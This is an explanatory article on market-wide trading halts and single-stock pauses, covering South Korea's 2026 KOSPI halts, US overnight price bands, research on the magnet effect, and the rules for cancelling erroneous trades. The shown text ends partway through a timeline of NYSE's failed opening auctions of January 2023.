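South Korea has far more experience with market-wide halts than the United States. On 15 October 2026 the Korea Exchange stopped share trading on its main market for 20 minutes, its ninth such halt of the year, according to Infostart's *A brutális zuhanás miatt leállították a tőzsdét Szöulban* (2026). Under its present rule, the United States has had four halts, all at the first level and all during ten days of a single crisis. The 13 and 20 percent triggers have operated only in tests.

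### Trading through the night

The market-wide halt applies only during regular trading hours, but shares also trade before and after them. Exchanges were due to add a night session on 6 December 2026, which would leave only one hour without trading on most weekdays. Walia (2026) reports in *Why 23-Hour Trading Won't Upend Securities Event Studies* that five exchanges have conditional SEC approval for the new session. The table shows which protections apply at each time of day once the night session begins.

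| New York time | Market-wide halt | Price bands on single stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 a.m.–3:25 p.m. | At 7%, 13% and 20% | Moving bands, automatic pauses |
| 3:25–4 p.m. | At 20% only | Moving bands, automatic pauses |
| 4–8 p.m. | None | None |
| 9 p.m.–4 a.m. | None | Fixed bands, no automatic pauses |
| 4–9:30 a.m. | None | None |

The SEC approved the overnight bands on 5 August 2026. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), each stock has two reference prices, the official close and the last regular-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20 percent below the lower of the two, and the upper band is 20 percent above the higher. If a stock closes at $100 and its last regular-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. is at $90, it can trade between $72 and $120 all night.

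The bands are even wider for low-priced stocks, because each band must be at least $3 from the reference price, or $1 if the stock closed below $1. So a stock that closes at $2.50 and stays there has no effective lower limit, because its lower band would be below zero.

If a price reaches an overnight band, trading continues inside the bands. The listing exchange may choose to halt the stock, but the stock then stays halted for the rest of the session. The exchanges' proposal, Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), says the exchanges expect too few orders at night for a reopening auction to work. The bands end at 4 a.m. because many companies publish results before the market opens, and the exchanges want prices to adjust freely to that news.

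The exchanges examined trades on Blue Ocean, which already operates overnight, and estimated that the bands would affect only about one security a day and less than 0.1 percent of volume. This estimate is a poor guide to a night like the one before 9 March 2020. Blue Ocean already rejects orders more than 20 percent from its own reference price, so the exchanges had to count trades beyond 18 percent instead and could not see the rejected orders.

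Overnight bands on single stocks also cannot stop a general fall. If every share dropped 12 percent at 2 a.m., they might all stay within their bands, and no market-wide halt could begin before 9:30. Futures have their own overnight limit. Once they are down 7 percent, nobody can sell them at a lower price, but shares can keep falling. A firm that buys shares at night then has no easy way to hedge them and may stop bidding.

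CoinGape's *Nasdaq Halts Futures Trading After 7% Surge, Stocks Surge at Market Open* (2026) reports that Nasdaq-100 futures rose 7 percent and hit their upper limit at about 9:20 a.m. on 23 November 2026, after Nvidia reinstated its chief executive. Rising prices cannot trigger a market-wide halt, so the stock market opened as usual ten minutes later.

The exchanges describe the fixed bands as temporary. They plan to study the first months of overnight trading and replace the bands by the end of 2027, probably with moving bands that may be narrower. They do not mention a market-wide halt at night in their outline for that second phase.

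## Do halts calm prices or speed their fall?

On each of the four halt days in March 2020, the S&P 500 fell further after trading resumed. The halts may have slowed those falls, made them worse or had no effect. Studies of halts suggest that a pause helps prices reflect new information but often leaves trading more volatile for a while. They also suggest that a trigger set too close to a market's normal daily moves may speed up a fall. All this evidence is limited because halts happen only on extreme days and nobody can observe the same day without one.

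### How a pause can bring in buyers

The classic argument for halts comes from Greenwald and Stein (1991). In their model, some investors want to buy after a sharp fall, but they don't know how much selling there is or at what price their own orders will execute. In a fast market, the price on the screen may be out of date by the time an order arrives. This uncertainty keeps buyers away, so the price falls further than the news justifies. A halt gives buyers time to learn how many shares are for sale, and the reopening auction gives everyone the same price.

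Suppose a share is worth $50 and heavy selling has pushed its price to $45. An investor who sends a market order might buy at $45, or at $52 if other buyers get there first. A limit order at $48 would stop her from overpaying, but if bad news then cut the share's value to $40, a faster trader could sell to her at $48 before she withdrew the order. Many investors will prefer to wait, and a halt that ends with an auction gives them a later chance to buy.

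This argument assumes that there are too few buyers and that the share has not really lost value. Guillaumie and colleagues, in a study for the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, say that if investors are selling because they need cash or have panicked, a halt gives better-informed investors time to step in and correct the price. If the share is truly worth less, they say, a halt only delays the fall, and prices are likely to be volatile when trading resumes. A trigger based on an index stops trading in both cases, because it depends only on the size of the fall.

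### The magnet effect

Subrahmanyam's 1994 model, which also covers trading on other venues, predicts that the prospect of a halt can speed a price fall. Traders who expect to sell later will sell earlier if a halt might stop them. If enough of them do so, the price moves faster toward the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Suppose an index fund closed at $100 yesterday and trading will halt at $93. Investors A and B both plan to sell in an hour. Selling at once would cost each of them an extra 30 cents a share. A has borrowed money and would lose $4 a share if a halt kept her from selling on time, while B would lose only $1. Each of them sells at once if

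chance of a halt × loss from a halt > cost of selling now

The table assumes that the price moves at random over the hour, with a standard deviation of $1.

| Price now | Chance of a halt within the hour | A's expected loss from waiting | B's expected loss from waiting | Who sells now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $95.00 | 5% | $0.18 | $0.05 | Nobody |
| $94.50 | 13% | $0.53 | $0.13 | A |
| $94.00 | 32% | $1.27 | $0.32 | A and B |
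| $93.50 | 62% | $2.47 | $0.62 | A, B and others with less to lose |

At $95.00, both investors wait. Mildly bad news then lowers the price to $94.50, and A sells. If her sale pushes the price to $94.00, B sells too, and the price may drop to $93.50. At that price, even investors who would lose only 50 cents have a reason to sell quickly. Without the trigger, A and B would have waited, and the price could have stayed near $94.50.

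Bargain hunters could break this chain by buying at $94.00. But a halt would lock them in as well, so they will want a lower price to take that risk. This is the main mechanism in "The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers", by the economists Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing. Vereckey describes their work in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from MIT's business school, where Chen is a professor. The economists compared the same model market with and without a halt. With a halt, prices were generally lower. As the market approached the trigger, volatility rose sharply, large drops became more likely and the chance of a halt grew faster and faster.

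The economists then checked these predictions against E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. They measured how far the market was from the nearest trigger at each moment. As that distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose, and price moves became more skewed toward losses. Volatility also rose more steeply close to the trigger, as the model predicts.

This test has the advantage of not depending on the few days when a halt occurred. However, the market can get close to the trigger only by falling a long way, and markets are usually volatile after a large fall, with or without a trigger. The E-mini results therefore fit the magnet effect, but they would also fit a market reacting only to bad news.

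### Three studies of March 2020

The exchanges' own study, by the MWCB Working Group, concluded that the halts had apparently made trading less volatile, as intended, and had done no damage. The group's advisers came from BlackRock, Morgan Stanley and four trading firms, including Citadel Securities and Virtu. The exchanges run the halts and would have had to redesign them if the findings had been unfavourable.

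The group found no magnet effect, partly on the grounds that prices fell past 7 percent after trading resumed. If the trigger alone had pulled the index down, prices should have bounced back after the halt. But this argument rules out only the extreme case in which the index would never have fallen 7 percent without a trigger.

Suppose the news justifies a fall of 9 percent. Without a halt trigger, the index would be down 7 percent at 11:00 and 9 percent at noon. With a trigger at 7 percent, traders hurry to sell before the halt, and the index is down 7 percent by 10:40. After the halt, it continues down to 9 percent. The trigger sped up the first part of the fall, and people who sold in the rush may have received worse prices, but the index still ends the day well past 7 percent.

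Researchers have to study the minutes before a halt to find a magnet effect, but three of the four halts in March 2020 began within six minutes of the opening. Any finding about how prices move as they near the trigger therefore depends heavily on 18 March, when the index fell for about two hours before the halt.

There is more evidence from after the halts, but it shows no clear pattern. On 9 March the index recovered to 5.5 percent below the previous close before falling again, and on 12 March it also rose at first. On 16 March trading resumed at lower prices, and on 18 March the index fell further before a late rally.

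The World Federation of Exchanges, the global trade association for exchanges, reports a second favourable study in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. Its researchers examined trades and quotes in stocks near the cut-off for membership of the S&P 500. On average, returns stabilised after the halts, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. Traders also tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts, which the researchers saw as evidence against a magnet effect.

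That is the most direct evidence against the magnet effect in March 2020, because a rush to sell should show up as aggressive orders. But it comes from the same few minutes of trading. The improvement afterwards is harder to interpret because the selling might have eased anyway, as with the rebound after CME's pause in 2010.

The association also compared the smallest companies in the index with companies just outside it and found no significant difference. Trading stopped in both groups, so the comparison can show whether index membership matters during a halt but not what the halt itself did.

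One less favourable result in the association's press release is that traders who supply bids and offers became more reluctant to do so after market-wide halts than after pauses in single stocks. The association's chief executive nevertheless said that US halts were "designed adequately".

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, a paper on the same four halts, uses difference-in-differences, which takes the change where a rule applies and subtracts the change over the same period where it does not. If volatility rises by 5 points with the rule and by 2 points without it, the rule's estimated effect is 3 points. By this method, the halts made stocks more volatile and widened spreads immediately after reopening. They also increased trading volume, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen most.

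Greenwald and Stein's theory predicts those extra purchases, and the paper concludes from them that the halts helped to stabilise the market overall. But a suitable comparison group is hard to find. A market-wide halt stops trading in every US share, so the comparison has to come from another day or market, where the news was different.

The academic paper and the trade association's study may not contradict each other, since trading can be rough in the first minutes after a halt and then improve. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped functioning as it neared the trigger in March 2020, and he thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts.

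### Pauses in single stocks

Pauses in single stocks are far more common, so researchers have more cases to study. Guillaumie and colleagues found that volatility in European securities was significantly lower after a halt than before it. They also found that spreads were wider after a halt and that halts did not harm price discovery. The researchers worked for ESMA, which writes the EU's guidelines on halts, but their paper presents their own views.

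Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, found a different result for volatility. They studied the single-stock pauses that US exchanges introduced after May 2010, using Nasdaq's order-book data and a difference-in-differences method. The pauses interrupted price trends and improved price discovery, but increased volatility and widened spreads. Traders changed their behaviour when they expected a pause.

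Both results on volatility can be right because the studies use different comparisons. Suppose a share's volatility falls from 10 to 6 after a pause, while in similar shares that did not pause it falls from 10 to 4. The pause seems to have reduced volatility by 4 compared with the minutes before it, but it has added 2 compared with the other shares. The European study compared volatility before and after pauses, so its result includes any calming that would have happened anyway.

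The US method comes closer to measuring the effect of a pause, but it depends on finding shares that really are similar. A share that falls far enough to trigger a pause may be in more trouble than one that does not, in which case it would have stayed more volatile even without the pause. The studies largely agree on price discovery and spreads. A pause seems to give traders a better idea of what a share is worth, but it does not immediately make the share cheaper to trade.

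### China in January 2016

China's first market-wide halt rule lasted four trading days, and critics of halts often use it as their main example. It took effect on 1 January 2016, after the stock market's steep fall in 2015, and used the CSI 300, an index of large companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges. According to Guillaumie and colleagues, a 5 percent fall in the index would pause trading for 15 minutes and a 7 percent fall would end it for the day.

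On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5 percent and trading paused. Soon after trading resumed, the loss reached 7 percent and the exchanges closed for the day. The same thing happened on 7 January, about half an hour after the opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

The two thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart, so after the first pause investors knew that a further fall of that size would lock them in until the next day. In terms of the earlier example, both the chance of a halt and the loss from one had risen, which gave even patient investors a reason to sell at once. The US rule leaves 6 percentage points between its first two thresholds, and the second brings only another 15-minute halt.

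The thresholds were also low for such a volatile market. Chen, quoted by Vereckey, calls the Chinese rule "clearly not a successful experiment" and says a country whose share prices normally move more needs wider limits, because tight ones will often stop trading after fairly modest news.

Publishing the thresholds may have contributed to the rush, since investors knew exactly where trading would stop. But if traders don't know how long a halt will last, they may be less willing to bid when it ends. Guillaumie and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether disclosure makes markets more or less stable.

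Investors were also worried about weak economic data, a falling currency and the planned end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, which may also have contributed to the falls. Chinese shares fell more than 5 percent on two further days that January, after the rule had ended. The speed of the falls after each pause fits the magnet effect, but two days that also had bad news are not enough to prove it. The case that the thresholds were badly chosen is stronger, because they closed the market for most of two days in its first week of trading that year.

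### South Korea in 2026

South Korea has the largest recent set of market-wide halts. A halt begins when the KOSPI, the index of the Korea Exchange's main market, has been down 8 percent for at least a minute. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) reports that trading stops for 20 minutes and restarts with a ten-minute auction. A fall of 15 percent triggers a second halt, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day.

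Only six such halts occurred before 2026, going by the running total in 뉴스토마토's *코스피, 7000선 붕괴…서킷브레이커 발동* (2026). The table shows the eleven that followed. Each figure is how far the index was from the previous day's close, and a dash means press reports of the halt give no figure.

| Date (2026) | At the halt | Lowest reported that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | −8.1% | −12.6% | −12.1% |
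| 9 March | −8.1% | – | – |
| 8 June | −8.4% | −8.8% | – |
| 23 June | −8.1% | – | −10.0% |
| 26 June | −8.2% | −9.0% | – |
| 7 July | −8.1% | −8.2% | −4.9% |
| 13 July | −8.1% | – | Nearly −9% |
| 28 July | −8.0% | Below −11% | −10.8% |
| 29 July | Below −8% | – | – |
| 15 October | Below −8% | – | −7.6% |
| 6 November | Below −8% | −8.8% | −6.0% |

The lows for 8 June, 26 June and 7 July come from reports written during the day. Some lows may also have come before the halt, as the 7 July low did.

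Press counts of the year's KOSPI halts differ because one series skipped a halt. 경향신문's *[속보]코스피, 8% 폭락에 서킷브레이커…올 들어 8번째* counted the halt on 28 July as the eighth of the year. The news agency Yonhap gave the next day's halt the same number, in The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Reports that followed the lower count made 15 October the ninth halt, and Yonhap made 6 November the tenth, in The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Counting the halts by date gives eleven, and there appear to have been no more by early December.

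The index closed below its level at the halt on four of the seven days with a known close, and above it on three. If halts had no effect and prices afterwards moved at random, about half the closes would be lower, so this record doesn't support either the claim that halts calm prices or the claim that they speed the fall.

Individual days differ a great deal. On 4 March, when investors feared a long war in Iran, the index was down 12 percent soon after trading resumed, according to 서울신문's *코스피 -12% ‘역대급 폭락’…5000선 붕괴 눈앞* (2026). Infobae's *El principal índice de Corea de Sur este 4 de marzo* (2026) reports a low of 5,059.45, almost 5 percent below the level at the halt. The market stopped again three trading days later, when high oil prices set off another fall (경향신문's *[속보]코스피 8% 폭락, 서킷브레이커 발동···20분간 매매 중단*).

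Prices recovered quickly on other days. On 8 June the fall had shrunk to 6.1 percent about ten minutes after the auction ended (서울신문's *[속보] 급락에 코스피 매도 사이드카 발동* (2026)). On 7 July the index regained more than 3 points by the close (이데일리's *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커 발동…올해만 6번째* (2026)). But on 13 July it kept falling after the halt and closed nearly 9 percent down (이데일리's *7000선도 붕괴된 코스피…올해에만 서킷브레이커 7차례* (2026)).

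The KOSPI partly recovered after the autumn halts. UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026) gives the close for 15 October. On 6 November the government held an emergency meeting and the index recovered some of its losses, according to International Business Times Australia's *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker*. The meeting could have contributed as much to that recovery as the halt did.

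The market stopped so often in large part because two memory-chip makers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, account for more than half of the KOSPI's weight. If both fall 12 percent and every other share falls 4 percent, the index reaches its trigger. A halt that covers every share also stops trading in shares with nothing wrong. On 7 July, 192 KOSPI stocks were up on the day while the whole market was closed, according to 양 in *코스피 올해 6번째 서킷브레이커…7400선까지 후퇴*.

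South Korea's halt also gives buyers less opportunity than the US one to show how much they want to buy. During the 20 minutes, traders can withdraw orders but cannot enter new ones, so buyers have to wait for the ten-minute auction. In a US halt, they can send new orders to the listing exchange right away. Greenwald and Stein's argument depends on buyers and sellers learning about each other, so it may apply less well in South Korea.

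### The sidecar

The Korea Exchange also has a weaker measure, the sidecar, which suspends only program orders, meaning those sent by computer programs, often for many shares at once. If futures on the KOSPI 200, an index of large companies, fall at least 5 percent from the previous day's close and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends program orders to sell for five minutes. It does the same to program orders to buy after a rise of that size (Im, 2026, *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*).

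The sidecar is meant to stop a shock in futures from spreading to shares through arbitrage. If arbitrage programs cannot sell shares for five minutes, the fall may spread more slowly. But they will also stop buying futures, which can leave the futures market with fewer buyers.

South Korea introduced the measure in 1996, and its present thresholds date from 2001. Between the start of 2026 and 23 September, the main market had 49 sidecars, almost twice as many as in 2008, the year of the global financial crisis. The smaller KOSDAQ market, which uses slightly different thresholds, had 32.

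The sidecar often failed to prevent a halt. On 23 June it stopped program selling at 11:40 a.m., and the whole market halted less than three hours later (세계일보's *8%대 급락에 코스피 서킷브레이커…사이드카도 잇단 발동*). On 26 June the gap was about an hour, according to Herald Business (2026). On 8 June the halt came first, and a sidecar began at 9:34 a.m., about a minute after the auction that ended the halt (세계일보's *반도체발 급락에 코스피·코스닥, 잇단 서킷브레이커*).

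But most sidecars were not followed by a halt. On 4 December program selling stopped for five minutes, and the KOSPI was down 4.5 percent shortly afterwards, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Nobody knows whether the index would have fallen 8 percent without the pause. Of the 26 sidecars on the main market up to mid-June, 14 suspended buying during rallies and 12 suspended selling, according to exchange data in 아시아투데이's *올해 서킷·사이드카 총 ‘45회’ 발동…10년 새 최대 폭증*.

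The Korea JoongAng Daily editorial *Policy failure is behind roller coaster market* argues that the sidecar may even increase volatility, because orders pile up for five minutes and then reach the market together. It points out that the United States abolished a similar measure in 1999 because it had done little to slow falls. The editorial offers no data on what happened after Korean sidecars, so its argument about orders piling up remains a hypothesis that anyone with records of the orders could test.

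Trading figures from 7 July raise a more basic doubt about the sidecar. Shortly after that day's halt began, programs had sold about 3 trillion won more in shares than they had bought, but those trading on arbitrage between futures and shares had bought 62 billion won more than they had sold. On that day at least, the link that the sidecar is supposed to interrupt was not pushing shares down. A rule aimed at program trading as a whole would still have held back the other sellers, but only for five minutes.

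The Korea Exchange has resisted calls to abolish the sidecar. It says the sidecar's essential purpose is to stop sudden shocks from passing between futures and shares (박, 2026, *"올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산*).

### Comparing halts with near misses

Researchers could learn more by comparing days that had a halt with days that narrowly avoided one. On 3 March 2026 the KOSPI closed 7.2 percent down without a halt, and the next day its fall reached the 8 percent trigger. A day when the index falls at most 7.9 percent is probably much like a day when it just reaches the trigger, except that trading continues. With enough days of both kinds, the difference in what happens next would measure the effect of the halt.

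The magnet effect could bias this comparison. If traders push the index down 8 percent because they expect a halt, some days that would have been near misses become halt days, so the two groups differ before any halt begins. Researchers would first have to check whether falls speed up near the trigger, for instance by comparing the time the index takes to go from 7 to 8 percent down with the time it takes to go from 6 to 7. They would also need to compare those falls with ones where no trigger is near, since panic can speed up a fall too.

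The US rule allows a comparison between trading with and without the threat of a halt, because the 7 percent trigger stops applying at 3:25 p.m. If the market is down 6 percent, traders have to worry about a 15-minute halt at 3:20 but not at 3:30. If volatility dropped at 3:25 on days like that, and not on ordinary days, the trigger would be a likely cause of the earlier volatility. But the S&P 500 is rarely down that far so late in the day, so there are few cases to study.

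South Korea's KOSDAQ market could serve as a comparison group on some days, because it has its own trigger and does not automatically stop when the main market, the KOSPI, halts. On 7 July the KOSDAQ index stood at 816.63 when the main market halted and at 816.43 about 15 minutes later, so the halt did not set off a wave of selling there. The comparison is not possible for 28 and 29 July, when both markets halted. According to 윤 (2026), in *[속보] 코스피·코스닥, 이틀 연속 동반 서킷브레이커…사상 최초*, that had never happened on two consecutive days before. The comparison is also limited because the markets contain different companies, and news about large chipmakers affects the KOSPI more.

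As of early December 2026, there appears to be no official review or published study of the year's Korean halts.

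## Which trades are cancelled as errors, and who decides?

An official at the exchange where a trade took place decides whether to cancel it, mainly by measuring how far its price was from a reference price. On 6 May 2010, the exchanges chose the threshold for cancellation after the crash and set it so high that most of the badly priced trades stood. They now set thresholds in advance. Since October 2022, a trade inside a stock's price bands normally stands even if someone made it by mistake.

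### How an exchange reviews a trade

NYSE's rule lets a firm ask for a review of a trade with "an obvious error in any term", such as the price or the number of shares, according to BNN Bloomberg's *NYSE Gets Wave of Sell Orders Unleashing Stock Market Chaos*. Exchanges used to judge such errors differently. Some cancelled a trade only if its price was beyond a set percentage, while others left more to an official's judgment. The differences caused particular trouble in the autumn of 2008, when volatile markets produced many more erroneous trades. In October 2009 the SEC (2009) approved the first common standard, which works like this:

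1. A member firm asks the exchange to review the trade, generally within 30 minutes. Investors who are not members have to go through their broker. An official can also start a review without a request.
2. The official finds the reference price, usually the last sale on any venue before the disputed trade.
3. The official compares the two prices. During regular trading hours, the trade must be at least 10 percent away from the reference price for stocks at $25 or less, 5 percent for stocks above $25 and up to $50, and 3 percent for stocks above $50.
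4. The official cancels the trade or lets it stand, generally within another 30 minutes. A firm that disagrees can appeal under the exchange's rules.

Suppose a share last sold for $40.00 and a trader then types the wrong price. If the share sells for $37.50, the price is 6.25 percent below the last sale and the exchange can cancel the trade. If it sells for $38.50, the price is 3.75 percent below and the trade stands, although the trader made the same kind of mistake. An official can also cancel a trade that both sides intended if its price is far enough from the last sale.

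A test based on the last sale can miss an error that lasts for days. In 2010, after an exchange offer, a class of U.S. Bancorp shares traded for several days at about a tenth of its value. Once the price had settled at the wrong level, each trade was priced close to the one before it. NYSE had to file an emergency rule to cancel the trades.

The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Clearly Erroneous Executions* (2014) made this a standing power. If traders misprice a security because of fundamentally wrong information about, for example, a stock split, an official must cancel the whole series of trades, regardless of the percentage thresholds. The official must act before trading starts on the day after the last trade in the series, and cannot cancel trades that have reached their settlement date. The same order added a duty to cancel trades executed during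 a halt, because the SEC reasoned that they should never have happened.

### The 60 percent cut-off of 6 May 2010

In May 2010 the percentages were only minimums, so an exchange could choose a higher threshold for cancelling trades but not a lower one. On the day of the crash, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel trades at least 60 percent away from the last price at or before 2:40 p.m. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC called this threshold relatively high, because exchanges typically used 10 to 20 percent for errors in one or a few securities.

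The exchanges and FINRA cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities. Nasdaq accounted for 59 percent of these. NYSE had none, probably because of its slow mode.

The table shows the roughly 102,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 10 percent below the 2:40 level. The last column applies the 30 percent threshold that the exchanges later adopted for events involving many stocks.

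| Distance below the 2:40 price | Trades | With the 60% cut-off | With a 30% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 76,813 | Stand | Stand |
| 30% to 60% | 10,313 | Stand | Cancelled |
| 60% or more | 14,473 | Cancelled | Cancelled |

By this count, about 86 percent of the trades stood. Subtracting the 17,201 trades cancelled at low prices from the 102,000 gives a slightly lower figure, 83 percent. This leaves out the other 3,560 of the 20,761 cancelled trades, because they were at prices above the 2:40 level. The two figures differ because the staffs drew on different data and because some of the cancelled trades took place before 2:40 or after 3:00.

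Many of the trades that stood were probably not errors. The whole market fell more than 5 percent in those minutes, so a price 10 percent below the 2:40 level could be reasonable at the time. The market's fall does not explain most of the 10,313 trades priced 30 to 60 percent below that level. Sellers in the trades that stood received about $656 million for shares that had been worth at least $763 million at 2:40.

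The 60 percent cutoff drew criticism mainly because nobody could have known it in advance. Suppose two investors each sold a share that had traded at $50 at 2:40, one for $20.00 and the other for $20.50. The first investor got the share back because the price was 60 percent down, but the second had to accept $20.50 because that price was only 59 percent down. A trader thinking of buying at $20 during the crash also had to guess whether officials would let the purchase stand, which was a reason to stay out of the market just when buyers were needed.

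Choosing the threshold after the trades have happened also exposes officials to suspicion, because firms then know which threshold would help them, and any choice favours some over others. The SEC did not accuse anyone of favouritism, but it said the process had not been clear or transparent enough and had reportedly added to the confusion. BATS, one of the exchanges, later said that the time taken to agree on a percentage had delayed the announcement.

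### The rules of September 2010

The exchanges proposed new rules in June. Schapiro argued that clear standards would give "certainty in advance" and help traders manage their risks (SEC, 2010). The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) put the rules into effect as a pilot on 10 September. The threshold for cancelling trades now depended on how many securities had potentially erroneous trades within five minutes.

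| Event | Reference price | Distance required |
|---|---|---|
| Trading pause in a single stock | The price that triggered the pause | 10% at $25 or less; 5% above $25 and up to $50; 3% above $50 |
| One to four securities, no pause | Usually the last sale | The same three percentages |
| Five to 19 securities, no pause | Usually the last sale | 10% |
| 20 or more securities, no pause | An earlier price that the exchanges choose together | 30% |

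For a leveraged fund that paused, exchanges multiplied the percentage by the fund's leverage.

Officials lost much of their discretion. After a pause, or in an event with five or more securities, they had to review the trades without waiting for a request and cancel every trade beyond the threshold. They could no longer choose a higher percentage. They could still weigh other factors, such as recent news about a company or overall market conditions, but only in the smallest events. The exchanges also deleted "extraordinary market conditions" as a ground for departing from the percentages. They kept an exception for computer failures, but only those of an exchange's own systems.

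Under the new rules, the exchanges would have cancelled more trades on 6 May, but still a minority. If they had applied the 30 percent threshold to every security, about 24,800 of the 102,000 low-priced trades, or roughly a quarter, would have qualified for cancellation.

The higher threshold for large events makes some sense, because a fall in many stocks at once is more likely to reflect real news than a fall in one. But it means that the exchanges cancel a trade 15 percent below the reference price if 19 stocks are affected, and let the same trade stand if 20 are. One commenter on the proposal warned that a trader could exploit this cutoff by causing an erroneous trade in one more stock.

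Another commenter objected to measuring the cancellation threshold from the price that triggered a pause. If a $20 share fell 10 percent and triggered a pause at $18, a trade executed before the pause took effect would now be cancelled only at $16.20 or lower, 19 percent below the original price. The commenter calculated that, for most stocks, this roughly doubled the range of prices at which trades stood.

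BlackRock and the trading firm CSS complained that exchanges could still choose the reference price in some cases. A fixed percentage gives little certainty if an official can choose the price it is measured from. BATS replied that the last sale is sometimes a bad reference price, for instance when that sale was itself part of the error. The SEC accepted the rules as a "productive first step".

### Knight Capital's mistaken trades

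The new thresholds were tested on 1 August 2012, when faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades in some 150 stocks in about 45 minutes after the market opened. Because the event involved more than 20 stocks, the 30 percent threshold applied. NYSE cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved at least 30 percent from the opening price. Most of Knight's trades stood, even though they were clearly mistakes.

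If Knight had paid $12.50 for a $10 share, the seller could have kept the money, because a price 25 percent too high was not far enough off for the trade to be cancelled. The exception for computer failures did not apply either, because the faulty system belonged to Knight and not to an exchange. In 2010 Knight had asked the SEC for a "principles-based approach" instead of fixed thresholds, particularly for rarely traded stocks and for sudden news. Such a rule might have let officials consider the cause of the trades, but the firms on the other side would then have had to wait for a judgment on millions of trades before they knew what they owned.

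### Changing the price instead

Four of the nine comment letters on the 2010 rules asked exchanges to correct the price of an erroneous trade instead of cancelling it, mainly because a cancellation can leave a firm with only one side of a hedge (SEC, 2010). If the exchange changes the price, the firm keeps both sides. The SEC did not adopt the idea for shares.

Futures and options exchanges use price adjustment more widely. At CME, trades inside the no-bust range stand, and staff can move the price of a trade outside the range to its edge. Suppose the E-mini is worth 1,100 and a mistaken order sells a contract at 1,080. With the 2010 range of 6 points, the adjusted price is 1,094. The seller loses 6 points instead of 20, and the buyer still makes 6. Sellers therefore have a reason to be careful, and buyers have a reason to bid when prices fall.

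Options exchanges' "obvious error" rules were not always consistent. SIFMA told the SEC in 2010 that making them consistent was critical, and the exchanges adopted a common rule in 2015. An official first estimates the option's theoretical price, normally from the best bid or offer just before the trade. The trade counts as an obvious error if its price differs from that estimate by at least a set amount of money, rather than a percentage. For an option worth less than $2, the amount is 25 cents.

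If one professional firm pays another $1.40 for an option worth $1.00, the exchange changes the price to $1.15. When an ordinary customer is involved, the exchange may have to cancel the trade instead, because a corrected price could be worse than the limit the customer set. Options exchanges also cancel trades made during a halt, as they did in March 2020.

### Should every trade inside the bands stand?

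Once stocks had price bands, the bands could conflict with the exchanges' rules for cancelling clearly erroneous trades. Suppose a large company's last sale and the reference price for its bands are both $60. The lower band is at $57.00, so the share can trade at $57.60. But that price is 4 percent below the last sale, beyond the 3 percent threshold for a clearly erroneous trade, so an exchange could cancel the trade even though the bands permitted it.

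When the exchanges proposed the bands, two commenters asked them to presume that trades inside the bands would stand. The exchanges decided to first study how the bands and the cancellation rules worked together. After the turmoil of 24 August 2015, an SEC advisory subcommittee took up the idea. Its chair, Eric Noll, argued that any trade inside the bands should stand and that officials should consider cancelling only trades outside them. Markets Media's *Exchanges Plan 'Clearly Erroneous' Revamp* (2016) also quotes Reggie Browne, head of ETF trading at Cantor Fitzgerald, as saying that traders had not been sure how exchanges would apply the cancellation rules in a market-wide event. He said clear rules would let him trade in a turbulent market without fearing that officials would undo his trades.

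The exchanges made the change in 2022. The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022) approved it for one of Cboe's exchanges from 1 October and expected the others to adopt nearly identical rules. NYSE's proposal, on Justia, made the same change. FINRA followed too, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Makes Permanent Pilot Program on Clearly Erroneous Transactions*. During regular hours, officials can now review a trade only in a few situations:

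- **The security has no bands.** Rights and warrants, for example, are outside the LULD Plan. The older percentages still apply to them.
- **An exchange's technology failed.** The failure must have let a trade execute outside the bands or during a halt.
- **The reference price was wrong.** This exception covers new issues, corporate actions such as stock splits, and stocks that resume trading after a pause without an auction.

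For stocks with bands, the distance required in these cases is the percentage from the LULD Plan, such as 5 percent for a large company. But officials normally measure it from the last sale, while the bands are based on a five-minute average price. The exchanges kept this difference because calculating the average for each disputed trade could delay a decision.

The 2022 rules made the pilot permanent. Outside regular hours, firms can still ask for a review under the older percentages.

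The change gives buyers more certainty, but it removes a remedy for small errors. A firm that mistakenly sells a large company's shares 4 percent too low cannot reverse the trade if the price was inside the bands. The case for the rule also depends on the bands being set correctly. The SEC acknowledged that one bad first trade in a new issue could misplace them and leave investors with no remedy, so it accepted the exception for wrong reference prices.

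### NYSE's failed auctions of 24 January 2023

Less than four months after the new rules took effect, NYSE failed to hold opening auctions for 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities. The timeline comes from the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026).

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Evening, 23 January | Staff start the backup trading system for maintenance. Afterwards they send the shutdown commands to the main system by mistake, so the backup keeps running. |
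| About 11 p.m. | An automatic check of the backup fails. Staff blame unfinished maintenance and mark the check as resolved. |
| 1:01 a.m. | The consolidated feed begins accepting connections. The backup connects first for 2,824 securities and sends quotes with a price of zero. |
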